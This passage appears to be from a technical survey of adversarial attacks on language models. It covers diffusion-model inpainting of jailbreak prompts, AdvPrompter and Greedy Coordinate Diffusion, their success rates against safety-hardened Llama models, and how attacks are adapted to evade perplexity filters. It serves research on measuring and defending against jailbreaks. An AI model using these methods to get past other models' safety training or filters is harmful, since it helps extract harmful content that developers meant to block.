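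The approach is recent. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found only four published attacks that use a diffusion model to generate inputs for text models, compared with eighteen for image classifiers.

### From response to prompt

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it gives the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $p(y \mid x)$. Finding a prompt for a chosen response requires the opposite, $p(x \mid y)$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

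$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(y \mid x')}.$$

The sum runs over every possible prompt, so no one can compute it. Hu and colleagues add, in their work on adversarial training, that ordinary models do not explicitly represent $p(x)$, the probability of the prompt itself. A model trained on whole documents provides this probability because it predicts the prompt like any other text. But scoring a prompt is much easier than finding one that scores well, and the rule alone gives no way to find such a prompt without a search.

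A diffusion language model is trained to restore tokens randomly removed from a passage, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*. The missing tokens may belong to a question or its answer, so the model learns to fill in either from the other. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) use this ability to generate prompts. They hold the response fixed and have the diffusion model fill in the prompt, a method they call inpainting. Generation requires no access to the target model or its gradients.

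The chance of sampling a prompt for a given answer depends on both how common the prompt is and how often it gets that answer. Suppose a vague question makes up 20% of all prompts and gets the answer 5% of the time, while a precise question makes up 1% of prompts and gets it 90% of the time. No other prompt gets that answer. The probabilities of each question occurring with the answer are 0.010 and 0.009, so 53% of the sampled prompts would be the vague question and 47% the precise one. Sampling raises the precise question's share from 1% to 47%, but still returns the vague one more often. Taking account of how common prompts are pulls the samples towards ordinary text, which GCG's loss does not do. It also means that many samples will fail, so a researcher has to test several.

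### How many samples it takes

Lüdke and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 1 and call a prompt successful if its average score on the target model is at least some threshold $\tau$. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one sampled prompt is successful. If $N$ samples are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-\alpha)^N$, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-\alpha)^N.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, at least one of 100 samples succeeds about 63% of the time, and at least one of 300 succeeds about 95% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about $3/\alpha$ samples, or 3,000 if $\alpha$ is 0.001.

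The formula holds for any independent guessing, including random tokens, for which $\alpha$ would be close to zero. The case for diffusion models therefore depends on how large they make $\alpha$. Lüdke and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful requests, with 2,000 samples each, and counted a request as a success if any reply scored above 0.5. The success rate was 100% on three ordinary chat models and 88% to 100% on three versions of Llama 3 8B (2024) that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

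Treating the success rate at different sample sizes as a direct estimate of $\alpha$, the chance that one sample succeeds, ignores how much $\alpha$ can vary between requests. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.02 for half the requests and zero for the rest, so that it averages 0.01. Then 300 samples would succeed on only about half the requests, compared with 95% if $\alpha$ were 0.01 for every request. A success rate over many requests therefore can't be converted into a single $\alpha$, and extra samples may add little once the easy requests have succeeded.

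### Two assumptions about fidelity

Lüdke and colleagues argue that $\alpha$ should be large enough to matter because language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they should largely agree on which prompts lead to which responses. They express this through a shared reference distribution $q$ over prompts and responses, which one can think of as the training data. They then make two assumptions using total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

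Surrogate fidelity requires the diffusion model's prompts for the chosen response $y^*$ to be close to the reference:

$$\text{TV}\big(q(x \mid y^*),\ p_\theta(x \mid y^*)\big) \leq \varepsilon_1.$$

Target fidelity requires the attacked model's replies to be close to the reference:

$$\text{TV}\big(q(y \mid x),\ P_f(y \mid x)\big) \leq \varepsilon_2.$$

The proof is short. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a prompt's average score on the target differs from its average under the reference by at most $\varepsilon_2$. Any prompt that scores at least $\tau+\varepsilon_2$ under the reference must therefore score at least $\tau$ on the target. Let $S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2}$ be the set of such prompts. The diffusion model's probability of drawing from this set differs from the reference's by at most $\varepsilon_1$, which gives

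$$\alpha \geq q(S_{\tau+\varepsilon_2} \mid y^*) - \varepsilon_1.$$

Suppose $\tau=0.5$, $\varepsilon_2=0.1$, and 5% of the reference prompts for this response score at least 0.6. If $\varepsilon_1=0.02$, then $\alpha$ is at least 0.03, and at least one of 100 samples succeeds with probability at least 95%. If $\varepsilon_1=0.05$, the lower bound on $\alpha$ falls to zero, which gives no guarantee about the success rate.

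Lüdke and colleagues call these assumptions mild, but the example suggests otherwise. When successful prompts are rare, $\varepsilon_1$ has to be even smaller, and small differences between models add up over a whole prompt. Lüdke and colleagues point out that, by Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that language model training reduces. If the divergence averages only 0.02 per token, it adds up to 1 over a 50-token prompt, and the inequality guarantees only that total variation is below 0.71. The method can still work when the bound guarantees nothing, so the theory is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

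Experiments give some support to the assumption about the generator. Lüdke and colleagues compared three diffusion models on the three versions of Llama 3 8B hardened with latent adversarial training (LAT), circuit breakers, and MixAT. LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activations, circuit breakers redirect internal states that lead to harmful output, and MixAT trains on a mixture of attacks.

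| Diffusion model | Training tokens | LAT | Circuit breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.58 trillion | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Models trained on more data had more successes, as the theory predicts. However, most of the gain is between Dream and LLaDA. Dream was first trained as an ordinary left-to-right model, which Lüdke and colleagues say made it worse at producing prompts from responses. The comparison between the two LLaDA models is cleaner and shows a much smaller gain from nearly nine times the data.

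Diffusion models further trained to answer questions were poor prompt generators. That training appears to remove their ability to work backwards from a response, so Lüdke and colleagues suggest that developers could limit misuse by releasing only these versions.

### What safety training changes

Safety training violates the second assumption by design. Suppose a harmful prompt has an average score of 0.9 under the reference, while the safety-trained model refuses and scores 0.02. Then $\varepsilon_2$ is at least 0.88, and with $\tau=0.5$ a prompt would need a reference score of at least 1.38 to count. No prompt can score that high, so the bound gives no guarantee for such a model.

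Lüdke and colleagues reply that the proof needs the assumptions to hold only for high-scoring prompts, and that the reference can be any distribution, even the safety-trained model itself. Choosing that model makes $\varepsilon_2$ zero. But the diffusion model must then produce the rare prompts that still work on an unseen model. Overlapping training data is no longer a reason to expect that it will, so this has to be tested experimentally.

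The formula for $N$ samples still applies. Safety training makes successful prompts rarer, and if it reduces $\alpha$ to a tenth, an attacker needs about ten times as many samples. The training stops the attack completely only if the generator can no longer produce any successful prompts. The high success rates on hardened models suggest that earlier defences left many such prompts.

Hu and colleagues tested the assumption from the defender's side by training models to refuse prompts that a diffusion model had generated. This should widen the gap between the target and the reference on the kind of prompts the method generates. Inpainting's success rate fell from 98% to 32% on Llama 3 8B and from 99% to 14% on Qwen2.5 14B. In a separate comparison, training on sixteen different prompts per request instead of one lowered the success rate from 54% to 22%.

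Excessive refusal, which can also make a model resist attacks, doesn't explain the improvement. On XSTest, which checks whether a model complies with harmless requests, the trained Llama 3 model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.46. But a version that had gone through ordinary adversarial training also scored 0.46, and inpainting still succeeded against it 88% of the time.

### A trained generator that writes from left to right

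Amortisation can also use an ordinary language model as the generator instead of a diffusion model. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) trains one to write a trigger to append to a given request. The loss is essentially GCG's plus a weighted fluency term, which GCG leaves out. Training alternates between searching for low-loss triggers and teaching the generator to reproduce them. The search needs the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

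Once trained, AdvPrompter writes a trigger token by token in one or two seconds, even for requests outside its training data. This is joint sampling, although the model never updates the tokens together. The main difference from inpainting is that AdvPrompter has to learn during training which triggers work, while a diffusion model fills in the prompt conditioned on the desired response.

With ten attempts per request, AdvPrompter succeeded on 87.5% of new requests to Vicuna 7B but only 7.7% of those to Llama 2 7B. A better starting point for training raised the Llama 2 figure to 46.1%. On Vicuna, a single attempt succeeded 33.4% of the time. If every request had that chance, ten independent attempts would have succeeded on 98% of them. The actual figure of 87.5% may be lower because some requests are harder than others, or because the generator's ten attempts resemble one another.

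### Coordinate search guided by a diffusion model

Sampling gives no direct control over the result, because a researcher can only draw another sample. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's greedy selection by measured loss but replaces the gradient with a diffusion model, which proposes tokens that are likely given the words on both sides.

The search starts from a blank text, which an ordinary chat model can't process properly. To test a candidate token, the method therefore has the diffusion model fill in all remaining blanks in one step and measures the loss of that draft. This could help with the earlier two-position trap. If the diffusion model has learned that $b$ in the first position goes with $b$ in the second, trying $b$ in the first position produces the draft $(b,b)$, and the search immediately measures its loss of 0.2. The advantage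 disappears once the second position has a word.

On 98 harmful requests, the method succeeded on 87.8% with Llama 3 8B and 82.7% with Llama 3 70B, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. When Turbal and colleagues chose at random instead of by loss, the share of runs that produced the exact opening they wanted fell from 100% to zero. Lüdke and colleagues, by contrast, found that steering their sampler with the target's probabilities was no better than using the same computation to draw more samples. Their different aims may explain the disagreement, since many prompts can lead to some harmful reply but few will produce an exact series of words.

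### Rewriting a request and adding a trigger

These results are hard to compare with those for triggers, because inpainting and Greedy Coordinate Diffusion generate the whole prompt, while a trigger is added to a fixed request. Every combination of a fixed request and a trigger is also a possible whole prompt, so at equal length, the best whole prompt is at least as good as the best combination. Fluency is also easier to achieve, since the generated words don't have to fit with fixed text.

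The probability analysis has the same form for a fixed request, but $\alpha$ becomes the chance that a sampled addition works with that request, which may be much smaller. Lüdke and colleagues found that fixing the beginning of the prompt reduced both variety and success. In some cases the diffusion model generated a refusal immediately after the fixed words. A sampled prompt is also not a universal trigger, because it is specific to one response.

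Hu and colleagues argue that a rewritten prompt need not keep its original meaning, because a developer wants a model never to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. That is reasonable for safety training, but less so for measuring how often an attacker gets what the original request asked for, because the rewritten prompt may ask for something milder.

Such drift occurs in an inpainting example that Turbal and colleagues print, where a request about tracking people's location became a request for an example of an app that misuses data. The reply described such apps in general terms. Drift can also happen when the request is kept fixed. Paulus and colleagues report a trigger that turned a request about cyberbullying into one about recognising it. The model explained how to prevent bullying, and their default test, which looks for stock refusal phrases, counted this as a success.

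Researchers usually check a reply by having another model grade it. When Paulus and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which scores how fully a reply serves a harmful request, success rates fell by 10% to 15%, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Turbal and colleagues use the average StrongREJECT score as an indirect measure of lost meaning. Their method averaged 0.69 out of 1 on Llama 3 8B and 0.71 on Llama 3 70B across the 98 requests, so most of its successes seem to have been substantive replies.

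Inpainting does less well under stricter tests. Lüdke and colleagues' success rates on the hardened models fell to 82% for LAT, 91% for circuit breakers and 45% for MixAT when the HarmBench classifier was the judge. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran inpainting with 512 samples per request and required a score of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Inpainting succeeded on 50% to 58% of requests to the ordinary Llama 3 8B, 25% to 32% with circuit breakers and 17% to 23% with LAT. They changed the threshold and the number of samples together, so the fall has at least two possible causes.

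Turbal and colleagues found an even lower rate, 22.9% on Llama 3 8B. They took prompts that Lüdke and colleagues had released, shortlisted 32 per request by loss and submitted only one to the final test. Their rate therefore measures how often a single selected prompt works, whereas the original 100% measures whether any of 2,000 worked. On Qwen2.5 7B the selected prompts succeeded 85.4% of the time but had an average StrongREJECT score of only 0.43, which suggests that many of the replies had little substance.

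Drawing many samples also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly passes one harmless reply in 1,000, and its errors are independent, then 2,000 harmless replies will produce at least one false success 86% of the time. In Limbach and colleagues' study, one author labeled replies that the judge had passed, without knowing which attack or model had produced them. They concluded that automated judges can overstate success rates by up to 213%, making the reported rate about three times the corrected one. If a fraction $p$ of passed replies are harmful and $K$ replies to a request passed, their correction counts the request as a success with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. This assumes independent errors, so it may correct too little when the judge makes the same mistake on many similar replies.

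All these tests grade the reply, so they detect a change in the prompt's meaning only when it makes the reply less harmful. Lüdke and colleagues also checked whether rewording alone explains their results. They had a version of Llama 3 without safety training paraphrase each request 2,000 times. The paraphrases succeeded on 59% of requests to the LAT model, 41% to the circuit-breaker model and 20% to the MixAT model, compared with 98%, 100% and 88% for inpainting. Rewording therefore explains only part of inpainting's success. But the paraphraser had instructions to keep the underlying request unchanged and the diffusion model did not, so some of the remaining gap may exist because the diffusion model could change the request.

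## How natural the triggers read, and what naturalness costs

Proponents of joint methods usually promise more natural text than greedy search, whose triggers are often criticized as gibberish. Researchers disagree about whether natural triggers require joint generation and how much using them weakens an attack. Both questions depend on how one measures naturalness, and the common measures often give conflicting results.

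### Automatic measures

The simplest measure of naturalness is how common the trigger's words are. In the film-review data, Song and colleagues found that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" have an average frequency of 14, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews, so a check for rare words would flag this trigger. But very common words dominate this average, and it ignores word order, so "the the the" would score far better than a sensible phrase about an obscure actor.

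Language-model loss, the logarithm of perplexity, takes word order into account. By this measure, the triggers from NUTS were closer to real text than the greedy ones. On the sentence pairs of SNLI, they even had a lower GPT-2 loss than the real sentences. That doesn't make them more natural than real sentences, because predictable words lower the loss and people often write unpredictable ones. NUTS also uses GPT-2's loss to choose its final triggers, so they were selected partly for scoring well on this measure.

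Low perplexity doesn't always mean people find a text fluent. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) altered SNLI sentences with a sampler that changes one word at a time. Its gradient-based version produced text with an average perplexity of 332, compared with 834 for a genetic algorithm. Yet when three volunteers ranked the texts from 1 (most fluent) to 3, the gradient-based version averaged 2.03 and the genetic algorithm 1.93. They ranked only 20 examples, so that difference could be chance, but the much lower perplexity brought no visible improvement in fluency.

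Song and colleagues also ran two online grammar checkers on the triggers. The table gives the number of errors per word.

| Triggers for | Scribens, NUTS | Scribens, greedy | Chegg, NUTS | Chegg, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.50% | 15.63% | 21.88% | 28.13% |
| Sentence pairs | 2.08% | 4.17% | 8.33% | 20.83% |

NUTS does better in every comparison, but the percentages seem to come from very little text. For each class, the paper lists triggers of three, five and eight words, a total of 32 words for the film reviews and 48 for the sentence pairs. All eight percentages match whole numbers of errors in texts of those lengths. On the film reviews, Scribens would have found four errors for NUTS and five for greedy search. The only sizeable difference is on the sentence pairs, where Chegg would have found four errors for NUTS and ten for greedy search.

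A grammar checker can miss a lot. By the same arithmetic, Scribens would have found only two errors in the 48 words of greedy text for the sentence pairs, which include "cats rounds murder pandas in alien spacecraft mars".

### What human readers noticed

Song and colleagues therefore also asked people, through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They built 450 pairs, each with a NUTS trigger and a greedy one, and five people judged which of the two was more natural, with "not sure" as an option.

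| Shown to raters | NUTS more natural | Greedy more natural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers alone | 77.78% | 10.93% | 11.29% |
| Triggers attached to real text | 61.16% | 21.69% | 17.15% |

NUTS's lead shrinks when the triggers are placed before real text. A phrase such as "combined energy efficiency" is good English but out of place at the start of a film review.

Comparing two triggers shows which is more natural, but not whether either is natural. Raters therefore also judged 675 texts individually, 225 of each kind, again with five ratings per text.

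| Text | Natural | Unnatural | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 83.11% | 14.40% | 2.49% |
| Text with a NUTS trigger | 44.27% | 50.49% | 5.24% |
| Text with a greedy trigger | 22.84% | 72.00% | 5.16% |

NUTS closes about a third of the gap in naturalness between greedy triggers and real text, but raters still called its triggers unnatural more often than natural.

Raters earned one cent per judgement, which gave them little reason to read carefully. Careless answers would tend to shrink the measured differences, so the real gaps may be larger. The small number of triggers is a more serious limitation. If the study used only the 15 triggers per method that the paper lists, its thousands of ratings measure those phrases precisely but the methods much less so.

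A reader can also find a text awkward without suspecting that a computer altered it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes testing suspicion directly by having judges guess which texts in a shuffled mix are real and which are altered. A text passes if the share of judges who call it altered is below a chosen limit.

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) argue that a yes-or-no judgment of whether a text is suspicious loses information. In one of their examples, an attack changes "graced" to "gaced" at the start of a film review, which a reader might take for a typo. Another attack turns the same opening into "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which looks much more suspicious, though an automatic checker might flag both. They instead collected ratings on a scale, trained a model to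 predict them, and used its predictions to make an attack produce less suspicious text.

The largest of these human studies was also the least favourable to the attacks. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people read texts from nine attacks that replace words in reviews. Participants identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered, and gave 28.14% of all altered texts a different sentiment label from the original. They also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28.14%.

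Most earlier studies of naturalness had fewer than ten participants, and Dyrmishi and colleagues consider their conclusions too optimistic. Their own results also suggest that making the wording fluent can change the meaning. BAE and CLARE, two attacks that use a language model to generate replacement words, did worst at preserving the label. People gave the original label to only 55.4% of their texts, barely better than guessing between two options, compared with 85.9% for TextFooler, which substitutes similar words. A language model generates words that fit the sentence, so it can replace "wonderful" with "terrible" and reverse the meaning.

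These attacks rewrite a text. A trigger leaves the original words in place but can still change what the whole input means, as "there is no" probably did in front of SNLI sentences. None of the automatic measures above would detect such a change.

### Whether natural text requires joint generation

Updating all the tokens together is not enough to make text natural. Guo and colleagues printed examples from GBDA, their relaxation method, with and without its fluency term. In a news item about the European Commission approving accession talks with Turkey, which the classifier had correctly labeled world news, the search with the fluency term changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and "Turkey" to "Barcelona". Without the term, the text contained non-words such as "Thecom" and "accessrage". In another item, the fluent version changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers", while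 the version without the term contained "doublearound".

The fluency term therefore led GBDA to produce real words and mostly correct grammar, though the text made little sense. It did not obviously weaken the attack. The classifier switched to business news with 100% confidence for the fluent version of the first item and 77% for the other version. For the second item, the figures were 98% and 96%. These two selected examples show that an attack can be both fluent and effective, but they can't show that fluency makes an attack stronger.

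Greedy search can also have a fluency term. Arockiaraj and colleagues tested this with grammar patterns and a perplexity penalty. The table shows a film-review classifier's accuracy under three-word triggers, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The random triggers are sampled words chosen by their loss, without gradients.

| Search | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% |
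| Random triggers | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Greedy search | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Greedy search with patterns and penalty | 4% | 12.1% |

On negative reviews, the restrictions weakened the attack by about three percentage points. On positive reviews, they appear to have strengthened it. A restriction can't improve the best trigger available, so the gain must come from how the search ran. For example, the restricted version kept five candidates at each step, and other tests in the paper suggest that keeping several helps.

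The main weakness of this result is that the triggers openly express opinions, which Wallace and colleagues and Song and colleagues had ruled out. One trigger for negative reviews is "wondrously radiant vitality". On positive reviews, random triggers such as "pointless sooooo lifeless" were nearly as effective as those found by greedy search. When Song and colleagues tested random three-word sequences without sentiment words, the best of 256 left accuracy at 49.17% on positive reviews and 32.79% on negative ones. The classifiers differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the triggers' strength in Arockiaraj and colleagues' table comes from the sentiment words rather than the search.

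Their results therefore don't show how much less effective an attack would be with grammatical triggers if the search had to find a less obvious weakness. They also collected no human ratings, and their perplexity penalty is mild. Perplexity must rise by 20,000 to outweigh one unit of the classifier's loss, so the penalty barely separates a perplexity of 50 from one of 1,000. Still, the search produced short grammatical phrases while choosing words one at a time.

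A language model makes a stronger reply possible. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack via Conditional Sampling for Text Classification*, wrote universal triggers with BERT, which fills in blanks. Their method starts with a trigger made entirely of blanks and repeats these steps:

1. Pick one position at random and blank out its word.
2. Have BERT give a probability to each possible word, based on the words on both sides.
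3. Draw a word from those probabilities.
4. Keep the new word or return to the old one, depending on how the trigger affects the classifier.

People found these triggers more natural than greedy ones in 78.6% of comparisons, or 71.4% when the triggers were attached to real text. The study had only 50 pairs, and its greedy triggers were not the ones Song and colleagues used, so it can't rank the method against NUTS. The triggers were still not good prose. One was "speedy empty constraints both on aimlessly", and some triggers for longer reviews contained openly emotional words such as "amazing". But the advantage over greedy search was about as large as NUTS's, even though the method changes at most one word per step.

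Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' sampler from 2020 also works one word at a time. It aims to produce each text $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi(x) = p_{\text{LM}}(x)\; C(\tilde{y} \mid x),$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}(x)$ is a language model's probability for the text and $C(\tilde{y} \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for the wrong label. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of a fluency term and an attack term. The sampler proposes a change from $x$ to $x'$ and, if the reverse change is equally likely to be proposed, accepts it with probability

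$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(x')}{\pi(x)}\right).$$

The sampler therefore always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a worse text. In the earlier two-position example, with $-\log \pi$ as the loss, the step from $(a,a)$ to $(b,a)$ raises the loss by 0.2. The sampler accepts this step with probability $e^{-0.2}$, about 82%, and can then go on to $(b,b)$.

Natural text seems to depend mainly on a language model influencing the choice of words, and much less on changing the words simultaneously. GBDA updated all the tokens together and still produced non-words when it had no fluency term. The BERT method changed one word at a time and did much better than plain greedy search.

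These samplers are still joint in another sense, because redrawing each word many times, given all the others, can approach a sample from a joint distribution over whole phrases. But they can also get stuck. If BERT gave probability one half to $(a,a)$ and one half to $(b,b)$, a sampler that started at $(a,a)$ would never leave, because $b$ has zero probability next to $a$. Methods such as NUTS, which change the whole phrase at once, still have an advantage when two good phrases have no acceptable phrases between them.

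### How much strength naturalness costs

Both of the more natural methods were weaker than greedy search. With eight-word triggers, the film-review classifier was up to 11 points more accurate against NUTS than against greedy search. The BERT method succeeded on 74.0% of negative reviews and 80.1% of positive ones in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, compared with 84.3% and 89.1% for greedy search. On the longer IMDB reviews, it was 13.9 and 7.5 points behind.

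Within NUTS, however, fluency barely weakens the attack. Song and colleagues compared the 256 candidate triggers for negative reviews and found a correlation of only −0.08 between the classifier's accuracy and GPT-2's loss, so the more fluent triggers were not clearly weaker. The fluency term in the final selection lowered the perplexity of the triggers for positive reviews from about 6,600 to 940 and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point.

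Choosing a fluent phrase from the generator's candidates therefore makes the attack only slightly less effective. If NUTS does worse than greedy search because its generator can't produce certain phrases, a generator with a wider range could narrow the gap while keeping the triggers natural.

Preserving meaning is a separate requirement from naturalness, and it can also make triggers less effective. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) describes triggers for a model that decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. A search that aimed only to fool the model reduced its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.264 overall. Adding a term that kept each claim close to its original meaning weakened the triggers. The original triggers had presumably worked partly by changing what the claims said, in which case the model was right to change its answer.

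### What a perplexity filter detects

Software can detect gibberish, which helps someone defending a chat model. A perplexity filter measures how unlikely a prompt is and rejects it, or sends it for further checks, if the figure is above a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two versions in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. One averages the loss over the whole prompt. The other divides the prompt into short windows and flags it if any window is too unlikely.

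Measuring perplexity in windows helps because a long, fluent request can hide a short piece of gibberish. Suppose a request has 40 tokens with an average loss of 3, followed by a 10-token trigger with an average loss of 9. The average loss over the whole prompt is 4.2, which gives a perplexity of about 67. A window that covers just the trigger has a perplexity of about 8,100.

On five chat models of the time, no more than 1% of prompts with GCG triggers passed the first filter, and none passed the second. The filters also flagged an average of 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions, which Jain and colleagues considered too many to reject outright. They suggest using the filter to decide which prompts need other defences.

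Jain and colleagues then added a fluency term to GCG's loss, as an attacker who knew about the filter might. The search couldn't find triggers that were both fluent and effective, and its success rate soon fell below that of requests with no trigger. Later work suggests that this failure was largely due to the search methods of 2023, a possibility they had raised. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that greedy search loses much of its success when triggers must read naturally.

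Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the language model in the filter with a table of word-piece counts. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of text. If $C$ is a count, the probability of token $w_n$ after $w_{n-1}$ is

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

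with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The perplexity of a window of $W$ tokens is then

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{W}\frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{\frac{1}{W-1}}.$$

A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs. If all seven have a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If one of them has a probability of 1 in a billion instead, the perplexity rises to 1,000. A defender can look up which pair caused the rise, whereas a language model's score is harder to explain. The table also gives the same score whichever chat model is under attack, which allows a fairer comparison of attacks. But it only covers neighbouring tokens, so it can't detect a sentence that changes subject halfway through.

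Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of natural text would pass. This filter stopped nearly all unmodified GCG triggers but had little effect on attacks designed to produce fluent text. They then adapted each attack to stay within the limit and ran it on 300 harmful requests. The table shows success rates averaged over ten chat models from 2023 and 2024.

| Attack | Without the limit | Within the limit |
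|---|---|---|
| Random token search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a language model) | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST (beam search with a language model) | 10% | 10% |

Each row shows the same attack with and without the restriction, so this is better evidence of how much the restriction weakens an attack than a comparison between two methods. The two token-level searches lost four to seven points and remained stronger than the attacks that produce fluent text by design. The random search also surrounds the request with a hand-written prompt, so its lead isn't due to token search alone. The comparison includes no latent search or relaxation method, so it can't show how joint methods would perform under the same restriction.

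Passing this filter is a much weaker requirement than reading naturally, because a threshold that admits nearly all natural text must also admit some very strange text. In tests on the same 50 requests, the random search succeeded against Llama 2 7B 90% of the time without a filter and 62% with this one. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the filter so that only 95% of natural text would pass, the search struggled to exceed 25%. A stricter filter therefore sharply reduces the attack's success, but it also rejects many more ordinary prompts.

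Filtering by a language model's own perplexity was no better as a defence. The random search again reached 62% on those requests, but it needed about four and a half times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter can look safer than it is simply because testing it properly takes so much computation.

The text used to train a filter also affects which users' prompts it rejects. Boreiko and colleagues took their counts from a dataset that is officially all English. The filter rejected 0.3% of their English requests, but 29.0% of the same requests in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean, so being in another language isn't enough to get a prompt rejected. They found the highest rates mostly in languages with complex word forms, and recommend more balanced training data and tokenizers that suit each language.

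### Fluent examples as training data

When developers train a model on adversarial text to make it more robust, fluent examples should work better than gibberish, according to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues. Real sentences occupy a small part of the space of possible texts, and a classifier can learn to handle gibberish without changing its behaviour on real sentences. Fluent examples lie among real sentences, so the classifier has to correct its behaviour there.

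Their measurements only slightly support this argument. They trained film-review classifiers on examples from their sampler or from the less fluent genetic algorithm, then attacked the new classifiers. The genetic attack's success rate fell from 98.7% to 93.8% against classifiers trained on its own examples, and to 92.4% against those trained on examples from the gradient version of the sampler. The gradient version still succeeded 99.7% to 100% of the time against every retrained classifier.

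They also measured ordinary accuracy on SNLI after adding 250 adversarial examples to the training data. With 10,000 ordinary training examples, the sampler's examples raised accuracy from 58.9% to 60.0%, while the genetic algorithm's gave 58.8%. With 100,000, the two methods gave about equal accuracy, at 73.5% and 73.6%. Fluent examples may help most when other data is scarce, but the gains are small.

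Fluent examples can also have the wrong label. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth, and the second originally had a device "near his mouth". The sampler changed this to "near his home", and the classifier switched from entailment to neutral. Neutral is arguably correct, since the first sentence doesn't mention where the man lives, so training the classifier to answer "entailment" here would teach it a mistake. Gibberish is less likely to cause this problem because it rarely gives a sentence a clear new meaning.

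Arockiaraj and colleagues retrained for 100 rounds and improved accuracy under attack much more, from 12% to 48% according to their abstract. They got the best result by training only on reviews with triggers attached, and accuracy on normal reviews also rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%. When they included the original reviews too, accuracy under attack reached only 33%.

The training clearly helped, but the experiment doesn't show whether the triggers' fluency contributed. Arockiaraj and colleagues tested the classifiers on triggers from Wallace and colleagues' unrestricted search, but they didn't train a comparison model on ungrammatical triggers. The classifier may just have learned to give less weight to the first few words of a review, which would protect it equally well against fluent praise and gibberish. Training one classifier on fluent triggers and another on ungrammatical ones,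 then attacking each with both kinds, would show whether fluency made a difference.

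## Whether joint triggers work on other models

Natural triggers might also work on more models. A gibberish trigger may lower the loss by exploiting quirks of one network, such as where training happened to put a rare token's embedding, and another network won't have the same quirks. A natural phrase is more likely to exploit associations between ordinary words, which any model trained on English could have learned. If joint methods produce more natural phrases, their triggers should transfer better.

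The assumption that gibberish exploits only a model's quirks is doubtful. Noise that means nothing to people also transfers between image classifiers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) cites several explanations from that field, including that different models learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that small changes can disturb. Language models may share such patterns too, and gibberish could exploit them as well as a sentence could.

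An invented model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a trigger's effect on any model is the sum of a part that all models share and a part specific to that model. Across candidate triggers, the two parts vary independently around zero with normal distributions, and their variances are $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_u^2$. If a search picks a trigger whose average effect on $k$ source models is $m$, its expected effect on a new model is

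$$m \cdot \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_u^2/k}.$$

If the shared and model-specific parts of a trigger's effect have equal variance, and the search uses one source model, half of the effect carries over to a new model. The other half is lost because the search tends to select triggers whose model-specific part happens to help on the source model, and this chance advantage doesn't carry over.

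The hypothesis is that the model-specific part of a trigger's effect varies less among natural phrases. If natural triggers keep two thirds of their effect on a new model and greedy triggers keep half, a natural trigger that lowers accuracy by 60 points on its own model would lower it by 40 on the new one. A greedy trigger that lowers accuracy by 70 points on its own model would lower it by only 35 on the new one, so the natural trigger would be the better one to transfer despite its weaker original effect.

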